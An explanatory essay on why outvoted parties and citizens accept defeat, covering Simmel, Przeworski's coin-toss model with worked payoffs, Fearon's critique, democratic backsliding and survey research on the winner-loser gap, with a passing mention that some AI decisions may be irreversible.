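# Losers' consent: why revisable outcomes make majority defeat acceptable, and what permanent AI decisions would change

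## What does it mean for the losing side to consent?

When 55 of 100 voters outvote the other 45, the 45 usually obey. They pay the tax they opposed, or live under the government they voted against, and most do so without being forced. Political scientists call this losers' consent. The losers are the parties or citizens outvoted in an election or on a single decision. Democracies depend on their cooperation, since few governments could force nearly half the population to comply with everything at once.

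The best-known explanation of why losers accept defeat comes from the opening chapter of Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991), as the political science website Good Authority explains. Politicians like power, and an election shuts some of them out of it for years. Their acceptance is even more puzzling when the loser is the sitting government, which commands the army. Przeworski, a game theorist, looked for self-interested reasons. In a working democracy, the rules are predictable but future election results are uncertain, so a party that loses today may win next time, and waiting can serve it better than fighting. An arrangement is self-enforcing when every party keeps to it because doing so serves that party better than breaking it. This explanation relies on defeat being temporary, so it is weakest where a majority settles something that no later majority can undo. Some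 decisions about artificial intelligence may be of that kind.

### Obeying and consenting

Compliance means obeying a result for any reason, including fear. Losers' consent is narrower because it requires the losing side to accept willingly that the result is binding and that the majority reached it properly. An observer who sees only that the 45 pay the tax cannot tell whether they consent or merely comply.

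The German sociologist Georg Simmel separated two reasons for a minority to yield, briefly in *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology* (1896) and at length in a 1908 essay on outvoting, available in English in *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*. He began by observing that majority rule, which looks obvious now, once did not. Medieval German village associations acted only when they were unanimous. An English nobleman who had spoken against a tax, or had missed the meeting, often refused to pay it. But requiring unanimity lets a lone objector force the consequences of inaction on everyone else. Until 1592, one dissenting member could paralyse the Cortes, the assembly of Aragon, which suited the kings of Spain.

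Under majority rule, the minority may yield because resistance is useless. Because the voters count as equals, the larger side is presumably the stronger, so everyone can see from the vote who would win a fight without having one. Simmel compares such a vote to the negotiations by which two hostile parties avoid a battle. The minority may also yield because it takes the vote as the decision of the whole group, and only this second reason comes near to consent. On this view, the group has a will of its own, the majority is the better guide to it, and the minority obeys the group it belongs to rather than the majority.

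Consent also places a heavy burden on the loser. Simmel observes that a group member must take part in what the others decided against his conviction, and that he shares responsibility for it.

Both accounts have weak points. Urfalino, in *The Conditions for Majoritarian Obligation*, repeats two old objections to reading a vote as a trial of strength: a bigger group is not always stronger, and strength creates no obligation. The objection about obligation doesn't undermine the account as an explanation of compliance, since people who think they would lose a fight will give in whether or not they ought to. The objection about numbers is more serious, because if the 45 include most of the officers, the vote count is a poor guide to who would win.

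Simmel called it an "entirely undemonstrable dogma" that the majority's opinion expresses the will of the group. He thought the idea workable only where interests are close enough to merge. The town of Leiden seems to have recognized this in 1266. Its eight jurors could decide court cases by simple majority, because they only had to apply existing law, but they had to be unanimous to admit an outsider as a citizen, a matter on which the townspeople's interests diverged.

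Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, calls the two kinds of yielding subjugation and recognition, and proposes to tell them apart by whether the minority could leave. A minority that could secede but stays has recognised the decision, whereas obedience is little evidence of recognition when the minority cannot leave. The test is rough, because people also stay for their jobs and families, but it suits Vobruba's subject, the European Union, where a government outvoted by its partners still has a majority at home. He hypothesises that acceptance is more likely when the minority's interests do not differ much from the majority's, when the minority can expect the decision to be reversed later, and when the disagreement does not follow territorial lines. These hypotheses suggest that acceptance will be hardest for a persistent minority, a group that repeatedly loses on the matters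 it cares about most.

Przeworski's losers fit neither of Simmel's descriptions exactly. They might have a fair chance in a fight, and they need not believe that the majority speaks for anyone but itself. They wait because they expect a turn in power. Strictly speaking, this explains compliance rather than consent, since a party that complies only on this calculation can stop when the calculation changes. Elsewhere in the same volume, Simmel also remarks that short terms of office and bans on re-election let people take turns commanding and obeying, which makes obeying somewhat easier to bear.

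The prospect of winning later does not always produce consent. Urfalino describes a dispute at the University of California, whose governing Board of Regents wanted professors to swear that they were not Communists. The regents voted on the oath at seven meetings between February 1950 and November 1951. One vote, 20 to 1, was for a temporary compromise. In the others, the majority shifted back and forth, largely depending on who attended. The oath's supporters won 12 to 6 in February 1950, lost 10 to 9 in July, and won again 12 to 10 in August, after which 31 professors who had refused to swear lost their posts. In October 1951, after a court ruling and some changes of membership, the opponents won 12 to 8.

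All of these decisions could be revised, and each side used the next meeting to annul the previous decision. Urfalino attributes this to the oath, which called into question the university itself, on whose behalf the regents were supposed to be voting. He still counts the possibility of reopening a decision among the things that justify majority rule. That possibility seems to help losers accept a result when both they and the winners want to keep the body that is deciding, and the regents were divided on that.

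### Losing office and losing a decision

A party that loses an election may regain office at the next one. If it was outvoted on a particular measure, a new majority can reverse that decision only if what the old majority did can still be undone.

Governments sometimes deliberately limit what their successors can do. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, a German study of whether democratic decisions should be reversible, cites a 1989 economic analysis by Persson and Svensson of how one government can narrow the choices of the next. Their examples were Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the settlement policy of the Likud governments in Israel. An opponent of the settlements who won a later election would still have to deal with houses that were already built and occupied.

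Przeworski wrote that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae comments that this is meaningful only if we assume that later majorities can correct the rules and that they can undo the consequences. These two assumptions need separate terms.

A rule or law is revisable when a later majority can change it. If parliament repeals a tax, for example, the next parliament can vote it back in. A decision is reversible when people can undo its effects in the world. Effects are strictly irreversible when nobody can undo them, and practically irreversible when undoing them is possible but would require sacrifices that no later majority would accept.

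Strict and practical irreversibility can be hard to tell apart when a building is demolished. Andrae's example is the listed railway station in Stuttgart. Once such a building is demolished, nobody can bring back the original, so that loss is strictly irreversible. But a faithful copy would serve almost as well, so the loss of a usable station is at most practically irreversible. Houses built across a disused railway line are a clearer case of practical irreversibility, because a town could buy out the owners and relay the track, but it is hard to imagine a council doing so.

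Andrae calls the cost of reversing a decision prohibitive only if it deters a whole society that would prefer the alternative. By that standard, building the Palace of the Republic in Berlin was a reversible decision, since the authorities later spent more than 100 million euros on demolishing it. Calling a decision practically irreversible therefore means predicting what later majorities will want and be able to afford. That prediction can be wrong, for example if the country grows richer or someone finds a cheaper way to reverse the decision.

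### Why neither property implies the other

Andrae argues that being able to change a law does not imply being able to change its outcome, or the reverse. A parliament that has chosen nuclear power can vote to abandon it, but the waste will still need safe storage for ten thousand years. Similarly, a council can withdraw a demolition permit the next morning, but that won't restore a building that has already been torn down.

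In the opposite and less familiar case, a decision's effects are easy to undo but no majority has the legal power to undo them. If a constitution fixed a tax rate for all time, the treasury could still charge a different rate and refund the difference, but no majority could legally order it to. Real constitutions contain provisions of this type, which lawyers call entrenched. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law puts certain principles beyond amendment, and most German jurists hold that the article also protects itself, even against the two-thirds majorities that can change other parts of the text. A country can also give up the power to revise a decision without any such clause. If it withdraws from a treaty, a later majority that regrets the withdrawal cannot reverse it by its own vote, because the other parties have to agree.

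Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. In Andrae's account, a society that makes a reversible choice keeps all its earlier options and may gain new ones as science advances, while an irreversible choice permanently removes some of them. Lock-in is a situation that has become strictly or practically irreversible. Andrae uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a long series of earlier choices has made one option better than all the others, even though some of the others might have been more efficient at the start.

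### Irreversible elections, temporary defeats

In the literature on democracy, the word "irreversible" appears to play the opposite role from the one it plays here. *Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996), which Przeworski co-wrote, sorted the governments of 141 countries between 1950 and 1990 into democracies and dictatorships. It defines a democracy as a regime that fills its main offices through contested elections, and a contested election as one with ex ante uncertainty, ex post irreversibility and repeatability.

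Uncertainty means that some member of the governing side could lose, even if the chance is small. When the Marxist Salvador Allende came first in Chile's 1970 presidential vote, the right-wing newspaper *El Mercurio* wrote that no one had expected this to be possible.

Irreversibility, in this definition, is the assurance that whoever wins the election may take office. Alvarez and colleagues illustrate its absence with El Salvador, where the dictator announced a free and honest election in 1929. His decree set out the date, the ballots and the polling places, and added that troops would be standing by at the polls in case the opposition won. Irreversibility therefore requires that losers who are in power, or who have the army's support, be unable to annul the result. It does not cover what the winners do in office.

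Repeatability means that the winners cannot use office to make it impossible for their rivals to win next time. Alvarez and colleagues write that all political outcomes must be temporary, and that even constitutional provisions can change by the proper procedure. So the result of an election has to stand, and the defeat has to be temporary. These requirements are compatible because the result decides only who takes office now, and the losers may still take it later.

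In the terms used above, the demand that outcomes be temporary covers revisable rules and the right to compete again. It probably could not cover effects in the world, since no electoral system can guarantee that a later government will be able to undo them. *Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, 2010) restates the three features with a weaker version of repeatability, which requires only that elections take place at regular and known intervals.

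Cheibub and colleagues apply the definition by asking whether voters choose the chief executive and the legislature, whether more than one party competes, and whether alternation has occurred. Alternation means that office passes from one party to another after an election, and they count it only if the election took place under the same rules that brought the outgoing government to power. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 until it lost in 1993 and left office. They code Japan as a democracy throughout because they assume the party would have left earlier if it had lost earlier. In Malaysia, the governing party failed to win an absolute majority in 1969, and the government then closed parliament and rewrote the constitution in its own favour. They code Malaysia as a dictatorship.

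The method cannot reliably classify Botswana. Its elections appeared fair to most analysts, but the same party had won all eight since independence in 1966, so nobody could say whether that party would have accepted defeat. Cheibub and colleagues list the country as a dictatorship and flag the entry as a possible mistake.

These tests all concern who holds office, so a country whose governments leave when they lose will pass them, even if each government does something that its successors cannot undo.

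## Why would a losing party wait for the next election rather than fight?

A party that loses an election could often do better in the short run by refusing to accept the result, for example by calling its supporters onto the streets or looking for allies in the army. Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* that whether the hope of winning later outweighs this temptation depends on how likely the party is to win and how much it loses in the meantime.

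The 1991 version was informal. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski modeled it as a game between two sides, drawing on joint work with James Fearon, who later criticized the argument.

### Governing by coin toss

Suppose that a coin toss, not necessarily a fair one, decides whether the incumbents stay for another term or leave. Voters play no part, so they cannot punish a bad government, and governments have no electoral reason to behave well. Przeworski chose this set-up to isolate the effect of expecting to take turns in office. If the rivals would keep the peace even under a lottery, then that expectation can be enough by itself.

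In each round the two sides divide a pie of size 1, which stands for everything a government can hand out or decide. The winner takes a share x, which is more than half, and the loser gets 1 − x. The incumbent wins the next toss with probability e. Each side then compares the value of continuing, D, with the value of fighting, R. D is what the side gets now plus the present value of everything it can expect from later rounds, and R is what it can expect from a violent conflict.

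Either side can end elections, the loser by rebelling and the winner by refusing to toss the coin again, so elections last only if D exceeds R for both. When it does, the arrangement is self-enforcing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winner of each round takes 0.7 of the pie and that both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value a payoff one round away at 0.9 of the same payoff today. A whole pie in every round from now on is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The side that wins a fight keeps the whole pie forever. If each side has probability q = 0.5 of winning and fighting reduces its payoff by 1, the expected payoff from fighting is R = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

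Let p be the current loser's chance of winning each later round. Keeping p fixed is a simplification, because holding office usually helps a party keep it, which Przeworski's e allows for. The loser gets 0.3 now. In each later round it gets 0.7 with probability p and 0.3 otherwise, which averages 0.3 + 0.4p. Later rounds together count nine times as much as the present one, so D = 0.3 + 9 × (0.3 + 0.4p) = 3 + 3.6p.

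If the losing party has an even chance of winning later rounds, its D is 4.8, and it waits. If it has one chance in ten, its D is 3.36, and it fights. The switch comes near p = 0.28, so a chance slightly better than one in four is enough here to make the party wait. The threshold is this low because the party could also lose a fight, and fighting would harm it even if it won.

The winner has to prefer elections too. With an even chance of winning each later round, it gets 0.7 now and 4.5 from those rounds, for a total of 5.2, compared with 4 from a fight. With these numbers, the winner would refuse to hold later elections if its chance of winning each one fell below about 0.17. Both parties therefore prefer elections as long as the current loser's chance in later rounds is between roughly 0.28 and 0.83.

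How good that chance has to be depends on how much the winner takes. The table uses the same example and changes only x.

| Winner's share (x) | Loser's value of waiting (D) | Loser waits if its chance (p) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 + 1.8p | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3 + 3.6p | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 2 + 5.4p | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 1 + 7.2p | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 9p | 0.44 |

A loser with a nearly even chance of winning the next election will wait even if the winner takes everything. A loser with almost no chance will also wait if the winner takes only 0.6. This gives a dominant party a reason to take less than it could. If its opponent has a one-in-ten chance of winning, taking 0.7 provokes a fight worth 4 to each side, whereas taking 0.6 leaves the dominant party with 5.82. Przeworski also finds that incumbents who can choose both x and e won't take everything under some conditions, if rebellion is damaging enough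 to both sides.

If everyone calculates like this, it is odd that losers ever rebel, because the winners should have foreseen the rebellion and offered more. *How Democracy Works*, a chapter of Przeworski's *Crises of Democracy* (2019), attributes these failures to uncertainty. A party may enter an election expecting to gain something and then find it has lost more than it can bear. The winners may have sincerely believed the loss would be tolerable. In Honduras in 1932, the losers rejected the election result and democracy fell.

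A party can also do damage without trying to overturn a result. According to Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, Przeworski counts a powerful group's attempt to destroy other people's confidence in the institutions as a separate form of non-compliance. This matters in the model because D depends on expectations. If a party comes to believe that its rivals will never hand over power, its p is close to zero, whether or not the belief is true.

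### How much can be at stake

Przeworski has since reduced the theory to two conditions, which he restated in a February 2025 public diary, reposted as *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary*. Elected governments must not make defeat too harmful to the temporary losers, and they must not make it impossible for voters to remove them. In the worked example, a government breaks the first condition by pushing x too high and the second by pushing p too low. The two conditions can partly make up for each other, since a party with a poor chance of returning to power may still wait if the winners are moderate.

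In *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism*, Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015) studied this trade-off for parties that can use force instead. They found that the larger the policy changes an election brings, the lower the incumbents' chance of winning must be for elections to take place and for parties to respect the results. They write that elections are competitive when their outcomes make "some but not too much difference".

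The table shows the upper limit. The lower limit is more surprising, since in the example nobody would fight if the parties always split the pie equally. One reason for it is that one side may be stronger. Suppose that side would win a fight with probability 0.7, so that its R is 6. An equal split gives it only 5 whoever wins the election, so it prefers to fight. If instead the winner of each round takes 0.8 of the pie and the stronger side wins four rounds in five, it expects 6.32 even just after a defeat. The weaker side, whose R is 2, expects 3.08 after a defeat, so both wait.

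*How Democracy Works* ties the answer to how much is at stake in an election. If policies stay the same whoever wins, people see no change in their own lives and lose interest in voting. If too much is at stake, some groups may find defeat very damaging, see little chance of winning later, and regard their losses as permanent or at least long-lasting.

Przeworski and his co-authors found that constitutional limits on what winners can do, the obvious remedy for high stakes, work only in some societies. Narrowing the gap between the parties' policies allows elections to remain competitive over a wider range of balances of military power where society is sharply divided, but not where it is homogeneous. A country may therefore have to choose between competitive elections and firm constitutional limits, although outsiders usually recommend both.

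Stakes also depend on what the losers can get between elections. *How Democracy Works* reports data collected by the political scientist Sebastian Saiegh, in which democratic legislatures approved 76 percent of government bills over 783 country-years. Riots were more frequent where parliament approved almost none of the government's bills and where it approved all of them. Przeworski takes this to suggest that politics stays inside the institutions when the government can govern but the opposition still has a say. The pattern fits the model, in which a larger 1 − x makes waiting easier, but it is a correlation. Unrest may also be why a weak government cannot pass its bills.

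### Two centuries of elections

If waiting depends on trusting the other side to leave office later, experience of governments changing hands should make waiting easier. Przeworski checked this in 2014 with about 3,000 elections worldwide between 1788 and 2008. He grouped them into "electoral spells", periods in which a country held regular elections of any kind without a coup, a civil war or another constitutional breakdown. He then counted how often governments had already changed hands within each spell.

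The first alternation, meaning a peaceful transfer of power between parties through an election, took nine elections on average. The second took only 3.4 more, and the third another 2.3. First alternations are rare partly because incumbents seldom lose and partly because those who do lose often stay in office. As of 2008, sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, had never had one.

Przeworski explains the pattern by noting that a government whose predecessor left office after losing has some reason to think its opponents would do the same. Where no government has ever left office after losing, the governing party may fear that defeat would bring prison, exile or death. He once told a Polish communist reformer that the regime would lose a competitive election, and the man answered that the important question was what they would lose. In the model, 1 − x may be far below zero in such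 a case.

Breakdown also becomes less likely with each alternation. Democracy broke down after three alternations in Germany in 1933, after four in the Philippines in 1972 and after five in Chile in 1973. The probability of breakdown fell to zero after more than six alternations, though the threshold would be nine if France in 1940 counted as a breakdown. Przeworski places the threshold for safety somewhere between five and nine alternations.

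These figures support the argument less firmly than they seem to. Only countries that survived a first alternation could go on to a second, and losing was probably already less dangerous in those countries. Some of the speeding-up would therefore appear even if nobody learned from experience. Few spells have been long enough to include six alternations, so the zero is based on a small group of countries.

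Income is the stronger predictor of whether a democracy survives. In the 1999 essay, Przeworski reported that a democracy with an income per head below $1,000 could expect to last about eight years, and one between $1,001 and $2,000 about eighteen. An expected life of eight years means a risk of breakdown of about one in eight each year. No democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055. These amounts are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power. In a 2026 interview, Gultasli's *Professor Przeworski*, he said that Thailand had been the only exception since, at a slightly higher income.

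The coin-toss model leaves out national income. One possible link is that a fight destroys more in a richer country, which lowers R. But rich countries also differ from poor ones in schooling, administration and much else, and any of these could help explain why a losing party waits.

Two other findings in the essay bear more directly on the prospect of return: democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. Parliamentary democracies could expect to last 72 years and presidential ones only 21. Przeworski suspects the reason is the advantage of sitting presidents, who won two out of three elections when they were allowed to run. Term limits then force them out even if voters want them to stay, so office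 changes hands without the incumbent losing an election.

Elections are still far from the only way to change a government. Przeworski (2024) counted, in the lecture slides *Democracy*, 555 changes of power through elections and 320 through coups since the Second World War.

### If a coin would do, why vote?

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, accepts that parties might keep to such a bargain but denies that it explains elections. He restates the 1991 argument with a rich party and a poor one. Whoever governs gets the whole pie for that round. A party that wins a fight governs forever, but fighting destroys a fraction α of every later pie. If the rich party would win a fight with probability q, both parties accept elections as long as the rich party's chance of winning an election lies between (1 − α)q and (1 − α)q + α.

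The width of this range is exactly α, the share that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the pie and the two sides are equally strong, each party must have a 40 to 60 percent chance of winning an election. If instead the rich control the army and would win nine fights in ten, they need at least a 72 percent chance, so an even election would not satisfy them. Each party's chance of winning an election has to be close to its chance of winning a fight.

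Fearon objects that nothing makes electoral odds match military ones, while anyone can design a lottery whose odds do. A coin with the right bias would work better than a vote, and so would taking turns on a schedule. If the parties can divide the benefits of office and dislike risk, they would do better still by letting one of them govern and giving the other a fixed share. In the worked example, two equally strong parties could take 5 each without holding any elections.

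Przeworski anticipated the point about a fixed share in 1999. No contract can cover every situation a government will face, so someone has to decide what the contract leaves open. If the same party always decides, it can use that power to weaken the other until the contract is worthless. So the parties settle what they can in advance and let control over the rest alternate. Fearon replies that this explains why control alternates but not why people vote, since elections would be a "bizarrely elaborate" way of tossing a coin. Przeworski also argues, as Simmel had, that a vote, unlike a coin toss, lets each side estimate how strong its opponents would be in a fight.

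Fearon's own explanation starts from a model in which a ruler divides resources among citizens and keeps the rest. Citizens can protest, at some personal sacrifice, but they remove the ruler only if enough of them protest at once. If each citizen sees only what he received, he can't tell whether others have a grievance too, and small protests go unnoticed. Under those conditions, the ruler gives the citizens nothing.

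Elections help because everyone knows when they are due. If the ruler cancels one or openly rigs it, citizens see the same signal at the same moment and can rebel together. The result also pools what they privately know about the ruler's performance. Everyone can see when a ruler loses and stays, so the threat of rebellion is usually enough to make a losing ruler leave. Fearon builds on a 1997 model by Barry Weingast, in which two social groups agree to rebel together if the sovereign violates the rights of either.

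Przeworski's loser accepts defeat because it expects another chance to win, whereas in Fearon's account the citizens enforce the bargain. Fearon's defeated ruler gets nothing after leaving office and comes from a large pool of possible rulers, so the hope of returning can hardly matter to him. He leaves because the citizens would otherwise throw him out. Real defeats often fit both accounts. In Democracy Paradox's *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (2025), a podcast interview, Przeworski described how Argentina's president responded to losing a provincial election. The president said that his side had lost, would learn from it and would win next time, which it did. Przeworski was not sure that the president was a democrat, and added that any attempt to resist the result would have brought a million people onto the streets.

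Fearon's account is the more convincing for governments that lose. It explains less about an opposition that loses again, because such a party holds no office that citizens could force it to leave. That party still seems to need the prospect of winning later as a reason to wait.

In *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2014) leave out the threat of popular revolt. They argue that most dictators who fall are brought down by members of their own regime. In their model, a leader faces insiders who may stage a coup. He can buy them off with money and posts, but he is in danger when these run short. Elections give each insider some chance of becoming leader, and so less reason to risk his life in a coup.

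Their model also meets part of Fearon's objection, because the leader's position brings prestige and status that he cannot divide and can share only by taking turns. A coin toss alone would not be enough, because a leader who lost it could simply stay. Bidner and colleagues therefore assume that voters will never again support someone who has ignored an election result. Such a leader can no longer offer his insiders a credible chance at the polls, and he faces the risk of coups from then on.

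The evidence offered for the model is about weak democracies. In 2012, 115 countries scored above zero on Polity, an index that runs from −10 to 10, but only 51 scored above 8. The rest mostly held competitive elections but placed few limits on the executive. Elections came before the other features of democracy, and the cited research shows that transitions have not generally led to redistribution. This is what one would expect if elites were settling matters among themselves. It is less clear that the model suits an established democracy, where the losing party is not a group of courtiers and usually cannot stage a coup.

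### Governments that close the way back

All of these accounts hold only if the winners leave the losers a real chance of winning a later election. Luo and Przeworski's *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (2023) examines backsliding, in which a government instead uses every opportunity to make itself harder to remove.

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which voters value democracy only for the policies it brings. In each period the incumbent can tilt the system a little further, which raises his chance of staying in office against the voters' will. The challenger may share the voters' preferences or may be more extreme than the incumbent. When the challenger is extreme, voters who want good policy now must keep an incumbent who is making himself harder to replace later.

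Democracy can break down here in two ways, which Luo and Przeworski call populism and polarization. Under populism, voters like the incumbent so much that they knowingly let him entrench himself in power. Under polarization, they will vote against him whoever the challenger is, so he can stay in office only by tilting the system in his favor. Democracy is safe when voters don't strongly like or dislike either politician.

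The danger for the losing party is that p, its chance of winning a later election, falls in small steps. In the worked example, waiting is still worth 4.44 to a loser whose p drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and 4.08 at 0.3. Fighting becomes worthwhile only at the last step, and by then the government may also control the police and the broadcasters. If the opposition's chance of winning a fight has meanwhile fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, its payoff from fighting, R, is only 3, and it does better by staying quiet even with hardly any hope of office. Its compliance would then not be evidence of consent.

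Timing is also difficult for the opposition because, as Przeworski told Gultasli, people who protest in the streets against a government that has just won an election look undemocratic themselves. But if they wait until the threat is plain to everyone, it may be too late.

Grillo and colleagues describe a 2022 model by Gretchen Helmke and co-authors in which fear of retaliation, rather than voters, restrains the winners. Two parties take office with equal probability, and each could tilt the rules while it governs. Both hold back because the first to cheat will face cheating from the other side from then on. This works only if neither party can tilt the rules by much and both can do so to a similar extent. A party that can do its rival far more harm than the rival could do in return has little reason to fear retaliation.

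Przeworski has had second thoughts about how widely his theory applies. In the diary entry of February 2025, he used his statistical model to estimate the probability of democracy dying in the United States, given its income and 23 past changes of party in the presidency. The result was one in 1.8 million country-years. Treisman (2021) had also found extremely low estimates from historical data. Przeworski was not reassured, because he thought that the Trump administration was attempting a revolutionary change in the relation between state and society, and he knew of no case in which an election had led to a change of that scope. He wrote that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand it.

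His doubts about the estimate seem justified. As he told Gultasli, democracies usually fell to military coups until about 2000, but elected incumbents have done most of the damage since then. A model fitted mainly to coups may be a poor guide to a government that weakens the courts and the press while still holding elections.

He does not think democracy is in general crisis, though his 2019 book was called *Crises of Democracy*. In the podcast of November 2025, he said he had come to separate the rise of far-right parties from threats to democracy, because such parties had entered European governments without undermining elections. He said the losing side just has to wait "as long as we have a chance". In 2026 he told Gultasli that the stakes in elections had risen in recent years and that democracy was truly in danger in the United States, which he regarded as largely an exception. He also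 pointed to Poland and Hungary, where governments that had been undermining democracy lost elections.

In Poland, the Law and Justice party had tried to take over the courts and the media. The opposition parties disagreed deeply, chiefly about abortion, but they agreed to restore democracy first and settle their disagreements afterwards, and they won the election. So p, the losing side's chance of winning a later election, can remain high enough to make waiting worthwhile even after a government has spent years trying to lower it, though nobody in the opposition could have been sure of that in advance.

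### Duty, habit and the party's own supporters

The oldest rival to the whole argument is that losers obey because they think they should. Maravall and Przeworski (2003), in *Why Do Political Parties Obey Results of Elections?*, contrast this cultural view with one based on interest. In the cultural view, people respect a result because they value the rule of law, feel bound by rules they agreed to, or have the temperament for it. In the interest-based view, they do so when it is in their best interest, given what everyone else is doing. Both views predict that parties in a working democracy will obey, so observing obedience doesn't show which is right.

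Przeworski rejected the appeal to duty in 1999. He did not see how the premise that everyone counts equally implies that the majority should prevail, and he knew of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people comply with the result. Survey researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on how voters react to defeat.

The two explanations, duty and interest, differ on when losers will stop obeying. If losers obeyed only out of duty, the size of the stakes and whether one party dominated the legislature should not matter much. The finding that democracies fall more often under a dominant party therefore supports the explanation from interest, but only weakly, since a party may have become dominant because respect for the rules was already low.

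Politicians often give both practical and democratic reasons for waiting until the next election. In 1919 some members of the British labour movement wanted to use strikes to win what they had failed to win at the polls. John McGurk, who chaired the Labour Party, told them this would be "both unwise and undemocratic", in a speech quoted in *How Democracy Works*. He added that a party which didn't believe in electoral politics had no reason to exist. Labour had not yet governed, so he could only hope that it would win a later election.

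Habit is harder to separate from interest. Przeworski calls peaceful alternation addictive, and the falling number of elections between alternations could reflect either a growing habit or better information about what opponents will do. A habit may well begin as a calculation. Observers could tell it was a habit only if the calculation changed and the losers still obeyed, which is roughly what a party does when it keeps contesting elections it no longer expects to win.

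The models also treat a party as a single player who decides whether to wait. *How Democracy Works* makes clear that this holds only where organisations can both mobilise their followers and send them home. Parties once had daily contact with their supporters, but many now operate mainly at election time and have lost much of their ability to discipline those supporters. Union members sometimes strike against agreements that their leaders have signed. Similarly, a party leader may decide that waiting is the better choice and concede on election night, while his voters decide otherwise.

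## How do citizens react to losing once, repeatedly and for good?

Party leaders who concede an election need their supporters to accept the defeat too. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have used surveys to find out whether they do, most often by asking people how satisfied they are with the way democracy works in their country. People who voted for a losing party are usually less satisfied than those who voted for a winning one. Researchers call this difference the winner-loser gap, and many have treated it as a measure of how far losers withhold their consent.

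### Unhappy losers who accept the result

In *Winners’ Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?*, Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026) object to using satisfaction as a measure. Answers about satisfaction also reflect the economy and people's opinion of the current government, and every democracy leaves some losers disappointed. Trust in the government, another common measure, is similarly weak because the losers voted against that government. Tomic and colleagues therefore also ask about democratic norms, such as whether the majority's will should always prevail, even over minority rights.

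Nadeau and Blais (1993), in *Accepting the Election Outcome*, asked people more directly whether a result should stand. After Canada's "free trade election" of 1988, they asked whether the voters had given the Conservative government the right to put a free trade agreement into effect. Ninety-three percent of the winners and 58 percent of the losers said yes.

Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan, in *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, asked 1,514 people in the United Kingdom a similar question in the first days of July 2016, just after the country voted to leave the European Union. Respondents could say that the government should accept the result and leave, or hold a second referendum. Only 37 percent of Remain voters thought it should accept the result.

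The same people also rated their satisfaction with democracy in the UK, and their answers were only loosely connected to whether they accepted the result. Among Remain voters who accepted it, 57 percent were satisfied, a slightly higher share than among the winners. Among those who rejected it, 37 percent were still satisfied.

The same answer can also mean different things in different countries. Farrer and Zingher (2018), in *A global analysis of how losing an election affects voter satisfaction*, give the example of a British respondent who is thoroughly dissatisfied with democracy but would hardly consider acting against the system. A Kenyan who gives the same answer may be much more aware that elections can end in violence, because this has happened within living memory.

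In *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026) measured acceptance of election results and willingness to protest against them. In March 2024 they showed 5,370 German adults five invented election results each, specifying the parties' seats in parliament, the governing coalition and the chancellor's party. Respondents rated each result from 0 (not acceptable at all) to 10. If they rated a result below 5, they also said how likely they were to join a protest against it.

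The respondents rated 55 percent of the results below 5. They put their likelihood of protesting above the midpoint of the scale for only 23 percent of the results. By their own account, they would probably have protested against about four in ten of the results they found unacceptable.

Even these figures are weak evidence of compliance. Someone who marches against a new government may still pay taxes to it. People may also call a result "unacceptable" when they mean only that they would hate it. And the results were hypothetical, so nobody had to decide whether to give up a day to protest.

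### How wide the gap is

*Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson and colleagues, uses a 1999 survey of 11,815 people in the fifteen countries then in the European Union. After adjusting for age, education, views of the economy and other differences, the researchers found that losers scored 0.14 points below winners on a four-point scale of satisfaction, about 5 percent of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. The gap was about twice as wide in newer democracies.

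Anderson and Christine Guillory had already found in 1997 that institutions affect the gap. Losers were more satisfied in countries that share power widely than in countries where a bare majority governs alone, and the reverse was true for winners. Proportional representation gives losing parties some seats and often some bargaining power, which in Przeworski's game amounts to a larger share for the loser.

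Farrer and Zingher checked whether this holds outside Europe. They first repeated the 2005 analysis on other European surveys and found a similar gap of 0.16 points. Then they compared electoral systems in four regions, with about 190,000 respondents in all.

| Region | Countries | Gap without proportional representation | Gap with proportional representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
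| Asia | 8 | 0.18 (mixed systems) | none |
| Africa | 13 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Latin America | 17 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

In Africa and Latin America, losers trailed winners in satisfaction by more under proportional rules, the opposite of the European pattern. Farrer and Zingher pooled the regions and found that proportional rules raise losers' satisfaction only in countries that have been stable democracies for about 40 years.

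One of Farrer and Zingher's explanations, close to Przeworski's view, is that after enough peaceful alternations, losers can count on many more elections in which they might win. But older democracies also have parties with well-known positions and more predictable coalitions, and Farrer and Zingher leave it to later research to distinguish these explanations.

The gap has also widened over time. *The development of the winner-loser gap* (Dawson 2026), a working paper from the University of Gothenburg, combines 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. The gap grew from 5.5 to 10.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, winners stayed about as satisfied as before, while losers became less satisfied and now answer much like people who do not vote.

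The average combines countries where the gap changed in very different ways. In Poland the gap grew because winners became more satisfied, and in the United Kingdom because losers became less satisfied. In the United States it shrank slightly, but only because winners' satisfaction fell even faster than losers'.

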